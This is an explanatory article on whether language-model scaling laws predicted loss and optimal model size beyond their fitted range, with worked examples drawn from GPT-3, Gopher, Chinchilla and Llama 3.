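# How well scaling-law predictions have held beyond the range they were fitted on

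## What is a scaling prediction, and what counts as a fair test of it?

In machine learning, a scaling law is a formula that relates a model's performance to its size, the amount of training data or the amount of computation used to train it. Researchers train a series of small models, fit a curve to the results and extend it to predict the performance of a larger model that nobody has trained yet. The practice matters most for large language models, the systems behind chatbots, because a developer can seldom afford to do the largest training run twice. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says the main reason for working on predictable scaling is that extensive tuning is not feasible at that size, so developers have to base their choices on smaller runs.

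The idea took its current form in 2020, when *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues) reported that the error of language models falls along smooth curves, some spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. Later that year, *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues) found similar curves for images, video and mathematics problems. Forecasting from such curves has proved harder than fitting them. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a survey by Li and colleagues which found that published scaling estimates were hard to reproduce and that those built from small models were unreliable.

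### Training, loss and compute

A language model is a program with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, it predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) in a text from the tokens before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the parameters so that the correct tokens would have received higher probabilities.

Loss is a model's average penalty per token on text it did not train on, and lower is better. The penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and a loss of 2.0 nats per token means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 13.5%. Some developers instead use bits per byte, which divides the total penalty by the text's length in bytes, to compare models that split text into tokens differently.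 Kaplan and colleagues warn that the constants in their formulas depend on the vocabulary and on how the text is split. A forecast of loss therefore applies to one body of test text and one way of splitting it, and a fair comparison has to keep both fixed.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a training run takes. Kaplan and colleagues estimate it at six operations per parameter per token, with two used to make the prediction and about four to work out how to correct the parameters. This gives C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Training a model of 1.5 billion parameters, the largest size in their study, on 23 billion tokens takes about 2 × 10^20 FLOP, or 2.4 petaflop/s-days (PF-days). One PF-day is 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP, the number of operations a machine completes in a day at 10^15 operations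 a second.

### The curve

The usual formula for loss as a function of compute is

L(C) = E + A·C^(-b)

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, and E is the irreducible loss, which no amount of scale removes. The coefficient A sets the height of the curve, and the exponent b sets how fast the rest of the loss, called the reducible loss, shrinks. Henighan and colleagues interpret E as an estimate of the data's entropy, or how unpredictable the data is, since even a perfect model could not always predict how a sentence will end. They interpret the reducible loss as the distance between the model's probabilities and the true ones.

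Subtract E from both sides, take logarithms, and the formula becomes

log(L − E) = log A − b·log C

This is the equation of a straight line with slope −b. A power law is therefore straight on logarithmic axes, where each step multiplies the value by ten, and it looks easy to extend with a ruler. With b = 0.15, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the reducible loss by 0.71, whatever the starting point. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) shows that halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/b) times as much compute, which is about 100 times as much here. The paper adds that an exponent describes one family of models over the range it was fitted on, and that moving to new data or a new training procedure can change both the slope and the floor.

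The examples below use the values 0.15 and 1.7, which are close to a well-known fit. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues wrote the loss as a function of parameters N and tokens D: L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where A and B are constants. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists their estimates, from more than 400 models, as E ≈ 1.69, α ≈ 0.34 and β ≈ 0.28. If a developer always splits compute between model size and data to minimize loss, the last two terms shrink at the same rate. The loss then follows a power law in compute with exponent αβ/(α + β), as *Small-Scale Experiments* sets out, which is about 0.15 for these estimates.

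Researchers cannot observe E directly, so they infer it from how the curve bends. In 2020 the language curves had not bent enough to do this. Henighan and colleagues fitted floors for images and video but got no meaningful estimate of the entropy of natural language. The language formula of Kaplan and colleagues has an exponent of about 0.05 and no floor, although they point out that the curve must flatten before it reaches zero.

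### A forecast from start to finish

Suppose a developer plans a run of 10^24 FLOP and first trains four small models with the same recipe. The figures are invented and lie exactly on a curve with E = 1.7 and b = 0.15.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 4.08 | 2.38 |
| 10^19 | 3.39 | 1.69 |
| 10^20 | 2.89 | 1.19 |
| 10^21 | 2.55 | 0.85 |
| 10^24 (forecast) | 2.00 | 0.30 |

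The developer finds the values of E, A and b that bring the curve closest to the four measured losses, then puts C = 10^24 into the formula to get a predicted loss of 2.00. The developer then trains the large model, which is expensive, and measures its loss on the same test text. The usual score is the gap between the predicted and measured losses as a percentage of the measured loss.

The fitted range here runs from 10^18 to 10^21 FLOP. The extrapolation distance, meaning the compute of the predicted run divided by that of the largest run in the fit, is 1,000. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2025) instead uses a "scale-up factor" that compares model sizes. If training data grow in proportion to model size, ten times the parameters means a hundred times the compute.

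The choice of formula matters more the further a prediction extends beyond the fitted range. At 10^21 FLOP, the curve in the table falls at almost the same rate as a curve with no floor and an exponent of 0.05. If both pass through the same point there, they differ by little more than 1% at 10^20 FLOP. At 10^24 FLOP, the curve without a floor gives a loss of 1.80, while the curve in the table gives 2.00.

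A forecast should also beat a simple baseline. The simplest is to assume that the large model will be no better than the best small one, and Choshen and colleagues found that baselines of this sort missed by 18% on average across the model families they collected. In the table, this baseline gives 2.55, which is 27% too high. For a run only ten times larger than the largest small one, it would be 11% too high. A 5% error is therefore respectable after a thousandfold extrapolation but rather poor after a tenfold one.

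### Who knew what, and when

The same curve and the same percentage can be strong or weak evidence, depending on what the forecaster knew when choosing the curve.

The weakest grade of evidence is a curve fitted after the results were known. The 2020 trend lines of Kaplan and colleagues belong to this grade for the runs they were fitted to, which they describe very well over eight orders of magnitude in compute. That fit is a good reason to expect the trend to continue for a while, but it doesn't test whether the trend continued, because different results would have produced a different line.

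In a held-out test, which is better, the researcher fits the law to existing runs except the largest, then tries to predict those. Choshen and colleagues collected data on 485 models in more than 40 families, fitted over a thousand scaling laws, and tested them on the largest models of each family. They estimated that the best achievable error is typically about 4%. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) reported lower errors on 245 runs from Hoffmann and colleagues. It fitted its formulas to the 221 models with up to 4 billion parameters and tested them on the larger ones. A power law missed by 1.34% on average, and a more flexible, curved formula missed by 0.79%.

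Those two averages cover only the large models whose loss was 3.15 or lower, which is 23 of the 24. Dropping one run may be sensible, but the rule depends on the outcome, which someone forecasting a future run doesn't have. Held-out tests generally have this weakness, because researchers already have the results when they choose how to analyze the data. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) discusses how decisions that depend on the data, such as how to filter it or which model to fit, can undermine a result whatever the method. A researcher who tries five formulas and reports the one that best predicts the held-out runs has in effect used those runs in the fit.

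A registered forecast is one the forecaster writes down before anyone could know the result. OpenAI did this for GPT-4's scores on a set of programming problems. Marin, an open model-building project, did it for the loss of a run that used 10^23 FLOP, according to marin-community's model card *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*. Choshen and colleagues found that one can generally estimate a model's final loss from about a third of the way through its training, so a forecast made partway through a run counts for much less unless the forecaster ignored the partial results. A public forecast is also stronger evidence than a private one, because outsiders hear of a private forecast only if the developer decides to mention it.

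Some cases fall between the grades. *Predict before you train* (2026), a study of models for particle physics, fitted a curve to runs of up to 3 × 10^18 FLOP and compared it with five models that the team trained after the fit, the largest at 113 times that compute. The mean error was 0.26% and the worst 0.66%. The paper calls the five models held-out, but the test was stronger than that term suggests because their losses did not exist when the team fitted the curve. A dated public record would also prove to outsiders that the team did not change the curve afterwards.

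The drawback of registered forecasts is that there are few of them, and one success may be luck. A held-out test over dozens of model families gives a spread of errors, including large ones, which can be more informative about how often scaling laws fail than a single accurate forecast.

### How a small miss in loss becomes a large one in compute

An error of 1% sounds negligible, but developers pay for compute, and in compute it is not. Turn the formula around and it gives the compute that a particular loss requires:

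C = (A/(L − E))^(1/b)

If the large run has a loss of 2.02, 1% above the table's forecast of 2.00, its reducible loss is 0.32 instead of the predicted 0.30. Lowering it to 0.30 would take (0.32/0.30)^(1/0.15) ≈ 1.54 times the compute, or about 54% more. If the loss is 2.004, only 0.2% above the forecast, the factor is (0.304/0.300)^(1/0.15) ≈ 1.09, or about 9% more compute.

Two things inflate the error. Most of the loss is a floor that scale cannot reduce, so 1% of the total loss is nearly 7% of the reducible part. The curve is also shallow, so the ratio corresponding to that 7% is raised to the power of 1/0.15, or about 6.7. The example is realistic. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, and their formula gives it a loss of 1.94, only 0.25 above the floor.

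Researchers already use this conversion to measure other kinds of damage. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) compares small models trained on data in which some documents recurred many times with a curve for models trained without the repetition. Losses 2 to 4% higher were equivalent to wasting 19 to 33% of the compute. The same percentage increase in loss corresponds to less wasted compute here than in the example above, because the curve is steeper (its exponent is 0.317) and the models' losses were further above its floor.

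The amount of compute equivalent to a given error in loss also depends on the loss floor, which is itself an estimate. With a loss of 2.0 and an exponent of 0.15, making up a 1% miss takes 89% more compute if the floor is 1.8, but 38% more if it is 1.6. Such figures show only the approximate size of an error.

Choshen and colleagues argue that one should not expect or require a forecast's error to be below about 4%. They found no widely adopted change in model design that had been justified by a smaller difference in loss, and restarting a run from different random numbers can move the loss by up to 3.5%. On the curve in the table, however, a 4% difference in loss corresponds to a nearly fivefold difference in compute. Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026), in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, present a training algorithm that by their measure saves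 up to 40% of compute, a saving most developers would want. On the same curve, that saving corresponds to a difference of about 0.8% in loss, which a forecast accurate to 4% could not detect. A 4% tolerance therefore looks too loose for choosing between training methods. The noise between runs is also probably smaller in a tightly controlled set, since the particle-physics forecasts all landed within 0.66%.

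All of this gets worse with distance. On a logarithmic scale, the error in the reducible loss is the error in the exponent times the logarithm of the distance. Suppose the developer's fit is exactly right at 10^21 FLOP but uses b = 0.16 when the true value is 0.15. At ten times that compute, the large run needs 17% more compute than planned to reach the predicted loss. At a thousand times, the forecast loss is 1.98 when the true loss is 2.00, and the run needs 58% more compute than planned.

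Tests on real models show errors growing in this way. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues became less accurate as the gap in compute between the fitted and predicted runs widened. Choshen and colleagues saw the same pattern in OPT, a family of language models with up to 175 billion parameters. They took part of the formula from earlier work and estimated the rest from one smaller OPT model. Their error in predicting the largest model was 15% when the smaller model had 30 billion parameters, 25% when it had 13 billion, and 37% when it had 8.7 billion.

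## Did GPT-3 land where the 2020 scaling laws said it would?

GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020, was the first big test of the 2020 laws, and its loss came within about 2% of the forecast. The forecast comes from a formula by Kaplan and colleagues for the lowest loss a developer can reach with a given amount of compute:

L(C_min) = (3.1 × 10^8 / C_min)^0.050

The loss is in nats per token and C_min is in PF-days. Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 11%. The formula applies to Transformers, the network design behind most current language models, and assumes plenty of text and the best model size for the available compute. Developers train on large batches of text so that many chips can work in parallel, but this wastes some arithmetic. C_min excludes that waste, so it is slightly lower than the compute they actually use.

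### The test

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) trained eight models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens. The largest, GPT-3, took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute to train. The paper's plot of loss against compute also includes six much smaller models, the smallest with 100,000 parameters. The paper reported that the power law from the 2020 scaling laws continued for two more orders of magnitude "with only small deviations from the predicted curve".

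How far GPT-3 was beyond the 2020 curve depends on where that curve ended. The largest models Kaplan and colleagues trained had 1.5 billion parameters, and training one for their usual length (about 131 billion tokens) takes roughly 14 PF-days. GPT-3 used about 270 times as much compute. But by their own rule for choosing model size, 1.5 billion parameters is the efficient choice at only about 1 PF-day. The efficient part of the curve therefore ended near 1 PF-day, and GPT-3 used about 3,000 times the compute at that point.

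At GPT-3's training compute of 3,640 PF-days, the formula gives a loss of 1.76 nats per token. Brown and colleagues plotted their losses instead of listing them, but Henighan and colleagues printed the line fitted to those runs, (3.47 × 10^8 / C)^0.048, which gives 1.73 at the same compute.

GPT-3's final loss was probably a little above that line. In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, Lukas Finnveden read the models' losses off their training curves. He calculated that GPT-3 used about six times the minimum compute that another of the 2020 formulas gives for its loss. That factor implies a loss of about 1.80, although this is a rough estimate from a plot.

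| Estimate for GPT-3's compute | Loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| 2020 formula, using all 3,640 PF-days | 1.76 |
| 2020 formula, corrected for batch size | 1.78 |
| Line fitted to the GPT-3 models | 1.73 |
| GPT-3 itself, inferred from Finnveden's factor | about 1.80 |

A forecast of no improvement beyond 1.5 billion parameters would have been much less accurate. The 2020 law for model size gives a fully trained model of that size a loss of 2.30, around 30% higher than GPT-3's.

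### Why the match is only approximate

Kaplan and colleagues trained their models on WebText2, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while GPT-3's training mix was 60% filtered Common Crawl (a large public scrape of the web) and 22% WebText2, with books and Wikipedia making up the rest. GPT-3 also had a context window of 2,048 tokens instead of 1,024, and more context makes the next token easier to predict. Henighan and colleagues estimated that these differences change the loss by less than about 2%. That is as large as the gap between forecast and result, so we can't tell how much of the gap is forecasting error.

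Compute also needs adjusting. GPT-3 trained on batches of 3.2 million tokens, and Kaplan and colleagues' correction for batch size reduces its 3,640 PF-days to a C_min of roughly 3,000, which raises the forecast loss to 1.78. Kaplan and colleagues also excluded embedding parameters, which make up the table that converts tokens into numbers. These are less than half a percent of GPT-3's parameters but nearly a third of the 125-million-parameter model's, so counting them would distort the lower end of the curve. Brown and colleagues excluded them from their plot as well.

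The slope is a better test than the height, since a change of text can move the whole line up or down. The exponent was 0.048 instead of the predicted 0.050. Between 1 PF-day and GPT-3's compute, that difference adds up to 1.6% of the loss. This is an impressive result for a line extended so far, although the curve is so shallow that a 2% miss in loss corresponds to a difference of about 50% in compute.

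Kaplan and colleagues published the formula in January 2020, four months before the GPT-3 paper, so they could not have adjusted it to fit the published result. They also had a second fit, with no correction for batch size, which gives 1.61 at GPT-3's compute and would have missed by 7 to 10%, but they had stated in their paper that predictions should use the corrected trend. The test still falls a little short of a registered forecast, because they did not write down a number for this particular run and its test text, and the line with exponent 0.048 was drawn after the new results were known.

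### Where the laws contradict each other

Kaplan and colleagues knew that their formula could not hold forever, and they estimated where it would fail. The trouble comes from how slowly the training data grow. Under their rule for efficient training, most additional compute goes into a larger model, and the number of tokens grows only as

D(C_min) = 4 × 10^10 × C_min^0.26

Ten times the compute therefore goes with only 1.8 times the data. A separate law gives the lowest loss that any model can reach from D tokens, however large it is and however long it trains:

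L(D) = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095

Substituting the first formula into the second gives the lowest loss that the data allow at each level of compute, about 1.98 × C_min^(-0.025). The main law predicts a loss of 2.66 × C_min^(-0.050), which starts higher but falls twice as fast, so the two lines cross. Beyond the crossing, the main law predicts a lower loss than even a perfect learner could get from the data, so at least one of the laws must fail at or before that point.

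Kaplan and colleagues put the crossing near 10^4 PF-days, 10^12 parameters, 10^12 tokens and 1.7 nats per token, but warned that these figures could be off by an order of magnitude in either direction. The crossing is uncertain because it is sensitive to small changes in the data rule. The paper has two slightly different versions of the rule, one in the main text and one in an appendix, and with the paper's rounded constants they give crossings a factor of ten apart.

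| Data rule | Compute (PF-days) | Parameters | Tokens | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 10^4 | 10^12 | 10^12 | 1.7 |
| 4 × 10^10 × C^0.26 (main text) | 1.1 × 10^5 | 6 × 10^12 | 8 × 10^11 | 1.49 |
| 2 × 10^10 × C^0.27 (appendix) | 1.1 × 10^4 | 1.2 × 10^12 | 2.5 × 10^11 | 1.67 |

The two lines are so close to parallel that raising or lowering either by 1% changes the compute at which they cross by about 50%. GPT-3 used a third of the compute at the published crossing, or a thirtieth of the compute at the crossing given by the main-text rule. Its good fit is therefore weak evidence about whether the breakdown was real.

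Later in 2020, Henighan and colleagues found the same contradiction in models of tiny images, 8 or 16 pixels across. The crossing point was again extremely sensitive to the exponent for model size, which they illustrated by changing that exponent by 5%. They pointed out that the lines had to cross somewhere, since two straight lines with different slopes always meet.

They also suggested how the contradiction might be resolved. A small model learns only part of what it could from a passage on the first reading. A larger model learns more, so for a while enlarging the model lowers the loss quickly even if the data hardly grow. This can't continue once a model learns nearly everything on the first reading. From then on, they proposed, the curve for compute would bend and follow the slower curve for data. They offered this only as a plausible hypothesis.

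The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist worked through the argument in *the scaling inconsistency*. Under the 2020 rule, a developer stops training when the loss is still about 10% above where the model would eventually settle. If a model gets closer than that in a single pass through its data, the developer can no longer follow the rule. In the plot by Henighan and colleagues, the smaller GPT-3 models are far from the data limit, but the full GPT-3 is close to it. This is reasonably consistent with the 2020 data law, which gives a loss limit of 1.64 for 300 billion tokens. GPT-3's loss was about 6 to 10% above that.

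nostalgebraist concluded that data would soon replace model size as the main constraint, and that training on text alone would not remain productive much past GPT-3. The second conclusion relied on a guess about supply. GPT-3 had already drawn on a filtered Common Crawl of 410 billion tokens, and nostalgebraist doubted that anyone could assemble many times more text of similar breadth. Finnveden was more optimistic and thought developers could get at least ten times past Common Crawl if there was enough money in it.

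### What happened beyond 10^4 PF-days

Developers never really tested this, because they stopped following the 2020 rule that data should grow slowly with compute. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that data and model size should grow in equal proportion, so each grows as C^0.5, where C is compute. Their model Chinchilla used about 6,800 PF-days, still short of the published crossing, and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The 2020 rule would have called for 200 to 400 billion. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, used some 440,000 PF-days, well past the crossing. It has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, whereas the 2020 rule would have called for around 1 trillion.

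Nostalgebraist correctly predicted that developers would turn to data, but underestimated how much text they would find. Llama 3.1 trained on about 50 times as many tokens as GPT-3.

It is harder to establish whether loss levelled off, because developers have changed their training text, vocabularies and context lengths, so a newer model's loss can't simply be compared with the 2020 line. In a lecture published by MIT OpenCourseWare, the speaker discussed the curve OpenAI used for GPT-4 and judged that scaling might eventually saturate but was not near that point. This is weak evidence, since it is one lecturer's reading of a plot. Comparing a large model with smaller ones trained on the same text is a much better check.

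Faster data growth would push the contradiction to much higher compute or remove it, according to a calculation that appears in neither 2020 paper. If D grows as C^0.5, the lowest loss the data law allows falls as C^(-0.0475), since 0.095 × 0.5 = 0.0475. The main law has an exponent of 0.050, so the two lines are almost parallel. Starting from GPT-3's compute and token count, they would not meet until about 3 × 10^16 PF-days. That figure is unreliable because Kaplan and colleagues also fitted a data exponent of 0.103, and with that value the lines never meet at higher compute.

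Increasing training tokens as C^0.5 would not keep the loss on the 2020 compute trend. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so parameters would also grow as C^0.5. The 2020 law for model size has an exponent of 0.076, so the loss could fall no faster than C^(-0.038), with model size rather than data as the limit. Even with the best split at every scale, the 2020 paper's combined formula for parameters and data gives an exponent of about 0.044 at most. These equations therefore imply that the loss must eventually fall more slowly than the predicted C^(-0.050), however developers divide their compute.

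### Does the crossing measure the entropy of language?

Kaplan and colleagues also conjectured that the crossing may mark the point where a model has learned all the reliable information in text. If so, the loss there, about 1.7 nats per token, would be a rough estimate of the entropy of language, and the curve should flatten at or before the crossing.

If the entropy were 1.7, the curve would have had to flatten almost immediately after GPT-3, because the line fitted to the GPT-3 models reaches 1.7 at about 5,500 PF-days, only one and a half times GPT-3's compute. With the main-text data rule, the same reasoning puts the entropy at 1.49, which would let the curve continue much further before flattening. The estimate is hard to test because it changes this much with the rounding of a constant.

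The image results count more directly against the idea that the crossing measures entropy. For images, Henighan and colleagues could estimate the loss floor itself. For the 16-pixel images, the data trend gave 2,013 nats per image and the compute trend gave 2,023. When they subtracted these floors, the curves still crossed in the remaining, reducible loss. The crossing was therefore above the floor, and in their proposed resolution the loss keeps falling after it, only more slowly. If language works the same way, the crossing marks a change from one kind of progress to another rather than the entropy of the text.

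Comparisons with other entropy estimates don't settle the matter. WebText2 has about 4.3 characters per token, so 1.7 nats per token is 0.57 bits per character. Claude Shannon's classic estimate for printed English, based on people guessing the next letter, was about 1 bit per character. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) reports an average model loss of 2.56 nats per token on its own collection of texts, or roughly 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character at three to four characters per token. That agrees with Shannon's estimate, but a model's loss is only an upper bound on the entropy, so the true value could be lower. It also surely differs between collections of text.

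Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a floor of about 1.69 nats per token in 2022, which is a closer match to the 1.7. The agreement is probably a coincidence, since they used different text and split it into tokens differently.

English may not have a single entropy per character. Shannon's results suggested that the entropy stops falling after about 100 characters of context, but *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, 2025) found that in many kinds of text it keeps falling to at least 10,000 characters. The models of Kaplan and colleagues had a context of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 4,400 characters. Even a perfect model with that much context would have a higher loss than a perfect model with more, so 1.7 could at best have been the entropy of English given 1,024 tokens of context.

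## Why did the 2020 laws get the best model size wrong?

Kaplan and colleagues' formula came within about 2% of GPT-3's loss, but their rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data failed badly. For the compute DeepMind used to train Gopher, a language model it described in 2021, the rule gives a best size of nearly 500 billion parameters, while later work gives about 70 billion.

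### The rule and the models that followed it

The rule has one formula for parameters and one for tokens, with C_min in PF-days:

N = 1.3 × 10^9 × C_min^0.73

D = 2 × 10^10 × C_min^0.27

Under the 2020 laws, a tenfold rise in compute calls for 5.4 times the parameters but only 1.9 times the data. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that "big models may be more important than big data". For Gopher's compute budget, the laws predict a best size of nearly 500 billion parameters. This assumes the batch size they recommended, at which C_min, the minimum compute needed to reach a given loss, is half the actual compute. Without that adjustment, the prediction would be about 800 billion.

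In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) say that the rule influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. Developers followed its direction more than its exact numbers. For GPT-3's compute, the rule gives about 310 billion parameters with the batch-size adjustment and 520 billion without it, well above the 175 billion OpenAI chose. Over the next two years, models grew while their training data stayed at roughly 300 billion tokens, as Hoffmann and colleagues pointed out when they introduced Chinchilla.

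| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1 | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

### Gopher missed its own trend

Gopher's results contained a warning sign. In *Scaling Language Models*, Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) trained six models with 44 million to 280 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens each, and plotted loss against model size on logarithmic axes. From 417 million to 7.1 billion parameters, the points lay close to a straight line. Gopher, the largest model, did not fit the line on many test sets. The trend held on PG-19, a collection of books, but was far off on Curation Corpus, a set of article summaries.

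Extending a power law from their published scores for the 417-million and 7.1-billion-parameter models to Gopher's size gives too low a loss. Gopher's actual loss is about 20% higher than the prediction on Curation Corpus and 17% higher on WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles. The extrapolation covered only about a 43-fold increase in compute, according to figures in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). On Curation Corpus, predicting no improvement over the 7.1-billion-parameter model would have been more accurate, with an error of 6%.

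Rae and colleagues suggested that either Gopher had too little training or loss stops following a power law at this scale. The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a few months later, which has separate terms for parameters and data, supports the first explanation. If every model trains on 300 billion tokens, the data term stays constant, so the loss curve flattens as the models grow. The same extrapolation, repeated on losses calculated from that formula, misses by about 11%, even though the formula assumes no change in how large models learn.

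An engineering fault may explain some of the remaining miss. Gopher stored its parameters in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, and Rae and colleagues later found that many updates were too small to register, so many layers stopped changing. But the 7.1-billion-parameter model used the same format, so the fault explains the miss only if it hurt Gopher more than the smaller model. That is plausible because Gopher trained with smaller updates.

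### The Chinchilla test

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They then estimated the best size in three ways:

- They trained each model size for four different lengths and recorded which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute.
- They fixed the compute at nine budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and varied the model size. A small model can't learn enough and a large one sees too little data, so the losses at each budget form a valley. They fitted a parabola to each valley and a power law to the nine lowest points.
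- They fitted the formula for loss in terms of parameters and tokens, and calculated the best split from it.

The resulting exponents for model size were 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, so with ten times the compute, the best model has about three times the parameters and trains on about three times the data.

For Gopher's budget, about 190 times the largest of the nine budgets, they put the best size at 40 to 70 billion parameters. The low end came from the formula, and *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, found that the formula had been fitted badly. The reported confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 experiments, but the team had probably run fewer than 500. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) lists the corrected constants, which give about 72 billion parameters for Gopher's budget, close to the high end of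 the range.

Hoffmann and colleagues chose 70 billion parameters for Chinchilla and trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens, using compute within about 3% of Gopher's. They tested both models on 19 parts of the Pile, a varied collection of text, and Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on all of them, with a median improvement of about 4%. Chinchilla also scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

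"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" made its prediction before the run, which makes the result stronger evidence than a held-out test, but the prediction was fairly coarse. The result shows that 70 billion parameters beat 280 billion at equal compute, but not that 70 billion beats 40 or 120 billion, because the paper had no other runs at that scale.

Chinchilla also had advantages unrelated to its size, including a better training algorithm and a more precise copy of its parameters. Those two changes clearly lowered the loss in a comparison at 680 million parameters. By the loss formula, the new split between parameters and data accounts for an improvement of only 1 to 3%, depending on whether one uses the corrected or the original constants, so some of the 4% improvement probably came from elsewhere. Hoffmann and colleagues also warned that four times as much training data raises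 the chance that test text leaked into it.

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" compared the 2020 rule with its own at 10^21 FLOP, where the 2020 rule gives 4.68 billion parameters and the newer one gives 2.86 billion. Of two models trained with the same settings, one close to each size, the smaller finished with the lower loss. The two rules differ by a factor of only 1.6 at that budget but by about seven at Gopher's, because an error in the exponent makes the predicted size more wrong the further the rule is extrapolated.

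### What went wrong in the small runs

Porian and colleagues reproduced the 2020 result and then removed its flaws one at a time, using more than 900 training runs. Their reproduction gave an exponent of 0.84 to 0.86, close to the 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues had measured before correcting for batch size. Counting the compute used by the last layer, which produces the probabilities for the next token, lowered the exponent to 0.70. Omitting that compute had understated the total by about 10% for the larger models but 90% for the smallest. Shortening the warmup, the early part of training when updates start small and grow, lowered the exponent to 0.60. The 2020 warmup lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model. Some small models should have finished training by then, so they used more data than they needed. Tuning the batch size and other settings for each model size brought the exponent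 to between 0.50 and 0.52, in line with Chinchilla. Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected a different cause, a mismatch between the length of a run and the schedule for shrinking its updates, but fixing that lowered the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57.

The published exponent of 0.73 already included a correction for batch size. When Porian and colleagues kept their tuned settings but restored the other two flaws, they got an exponent of 0.717.

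Pearce and Song attribute most of the error to how the 2020 study counted parameters. They used the Chinchilla formula to simulate models in the 2020 size range, left embedding parameters out of the count, and found that the best model size grew with compute with an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78. Their explanation does not cover learning-rate warmup. Porian and colleagues probably have the fuller explanation, since they trained real models at roughly the 2020 scale, while the largest model Pearce and Song trained had 4.6 million parameters.

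The quality of the fit would not have revealed the problem. In the reproduction by Porian and colleagues, the flawed power law explained at least 99.8% of the variation in the best model size. The flaws distorted small models most and faded smoothly as models grew, so they changed the slope of the line but left it almost perfectly straight.

### Why the loss forecast survived

The same study could be so wrong about the best size and still nearly right about loss because loss barely changes near the best size. Loss is at its minimum there, so its slope is zero. A small error in size therefore raises the loss by almost nothing, and doubling the error (on a logarithmic scale) roughly quadruples the increase. Kaplan and colleagues had calculated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most 20% more compute to reach the same loss.

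Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, loss changes little near the best model size at Gopher's compute of 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP. The last column gives the compute needed to reach each row's loss with the best split between model size and training data, as a share of Gopher's compute.

| Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss | Compute needed with the best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 billion | 2.4 trillion | 1.978 | 89% |
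| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.974 | 100% |
| 280 billion | 340 billion | 1.993 | 53% |
| 485 billion (2020 rule) | 200 billion | 2.012 | 30% |

Following the 2020 rule exactly would have wasted 70% of the compute but raised the loss by only about 2%, no more than the error in the GPT-3 forecast. A good loss forecast is therefore weak evidence that the developer chose the right model size.

The long warmup and large batches made the small models' losses too high, while leaving the last layer out of the count made their compute look too low. Porian and colleagues found that these errors nearly cancelled in the curve of loss against compute, which they said may be a coincidence.

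### Does the Chinchilla rule hold further out?

Hoffmann and colleagues thought their own rule might still overestimate the best model size for very large compute budgets. They had ordered their best results by compute and fitted separate lines to the first, middle and last thirds, and the differing slopes suggested that the trend was curved.

*Agentic Large Language Models* stresses that the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter minimizes loss only for a fixed training budget, and developers often over-train smaller models because they are cheaper to run. For its largest Llama 3 model, however, Meta aimed for the compute-optimal size. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the company fitted parabolas at budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP and extended the trend to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, 3,800 times the largest fitted budget. The extended trend gave an optimum of 402 billion parameters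 and 16.55 trillion tokens, and Meta settled on 405 billion parameters.

At that budget, the Chinchilla rule gives roughly 550 billion parameters and 11.6 trillion tokens. Meta estimated a smaller model, as the curvature suggests, but it used different training text and a different vocabulary. The estimate was also very sensitive to the exponent for tokens. The value printed in Meta's paper, 0.53, gives about 10.5 trillion tokens, while 0.537 gives nearly 16 trillion. Meta was not too concerned about precision, because its valleys became flatter as compute increased.

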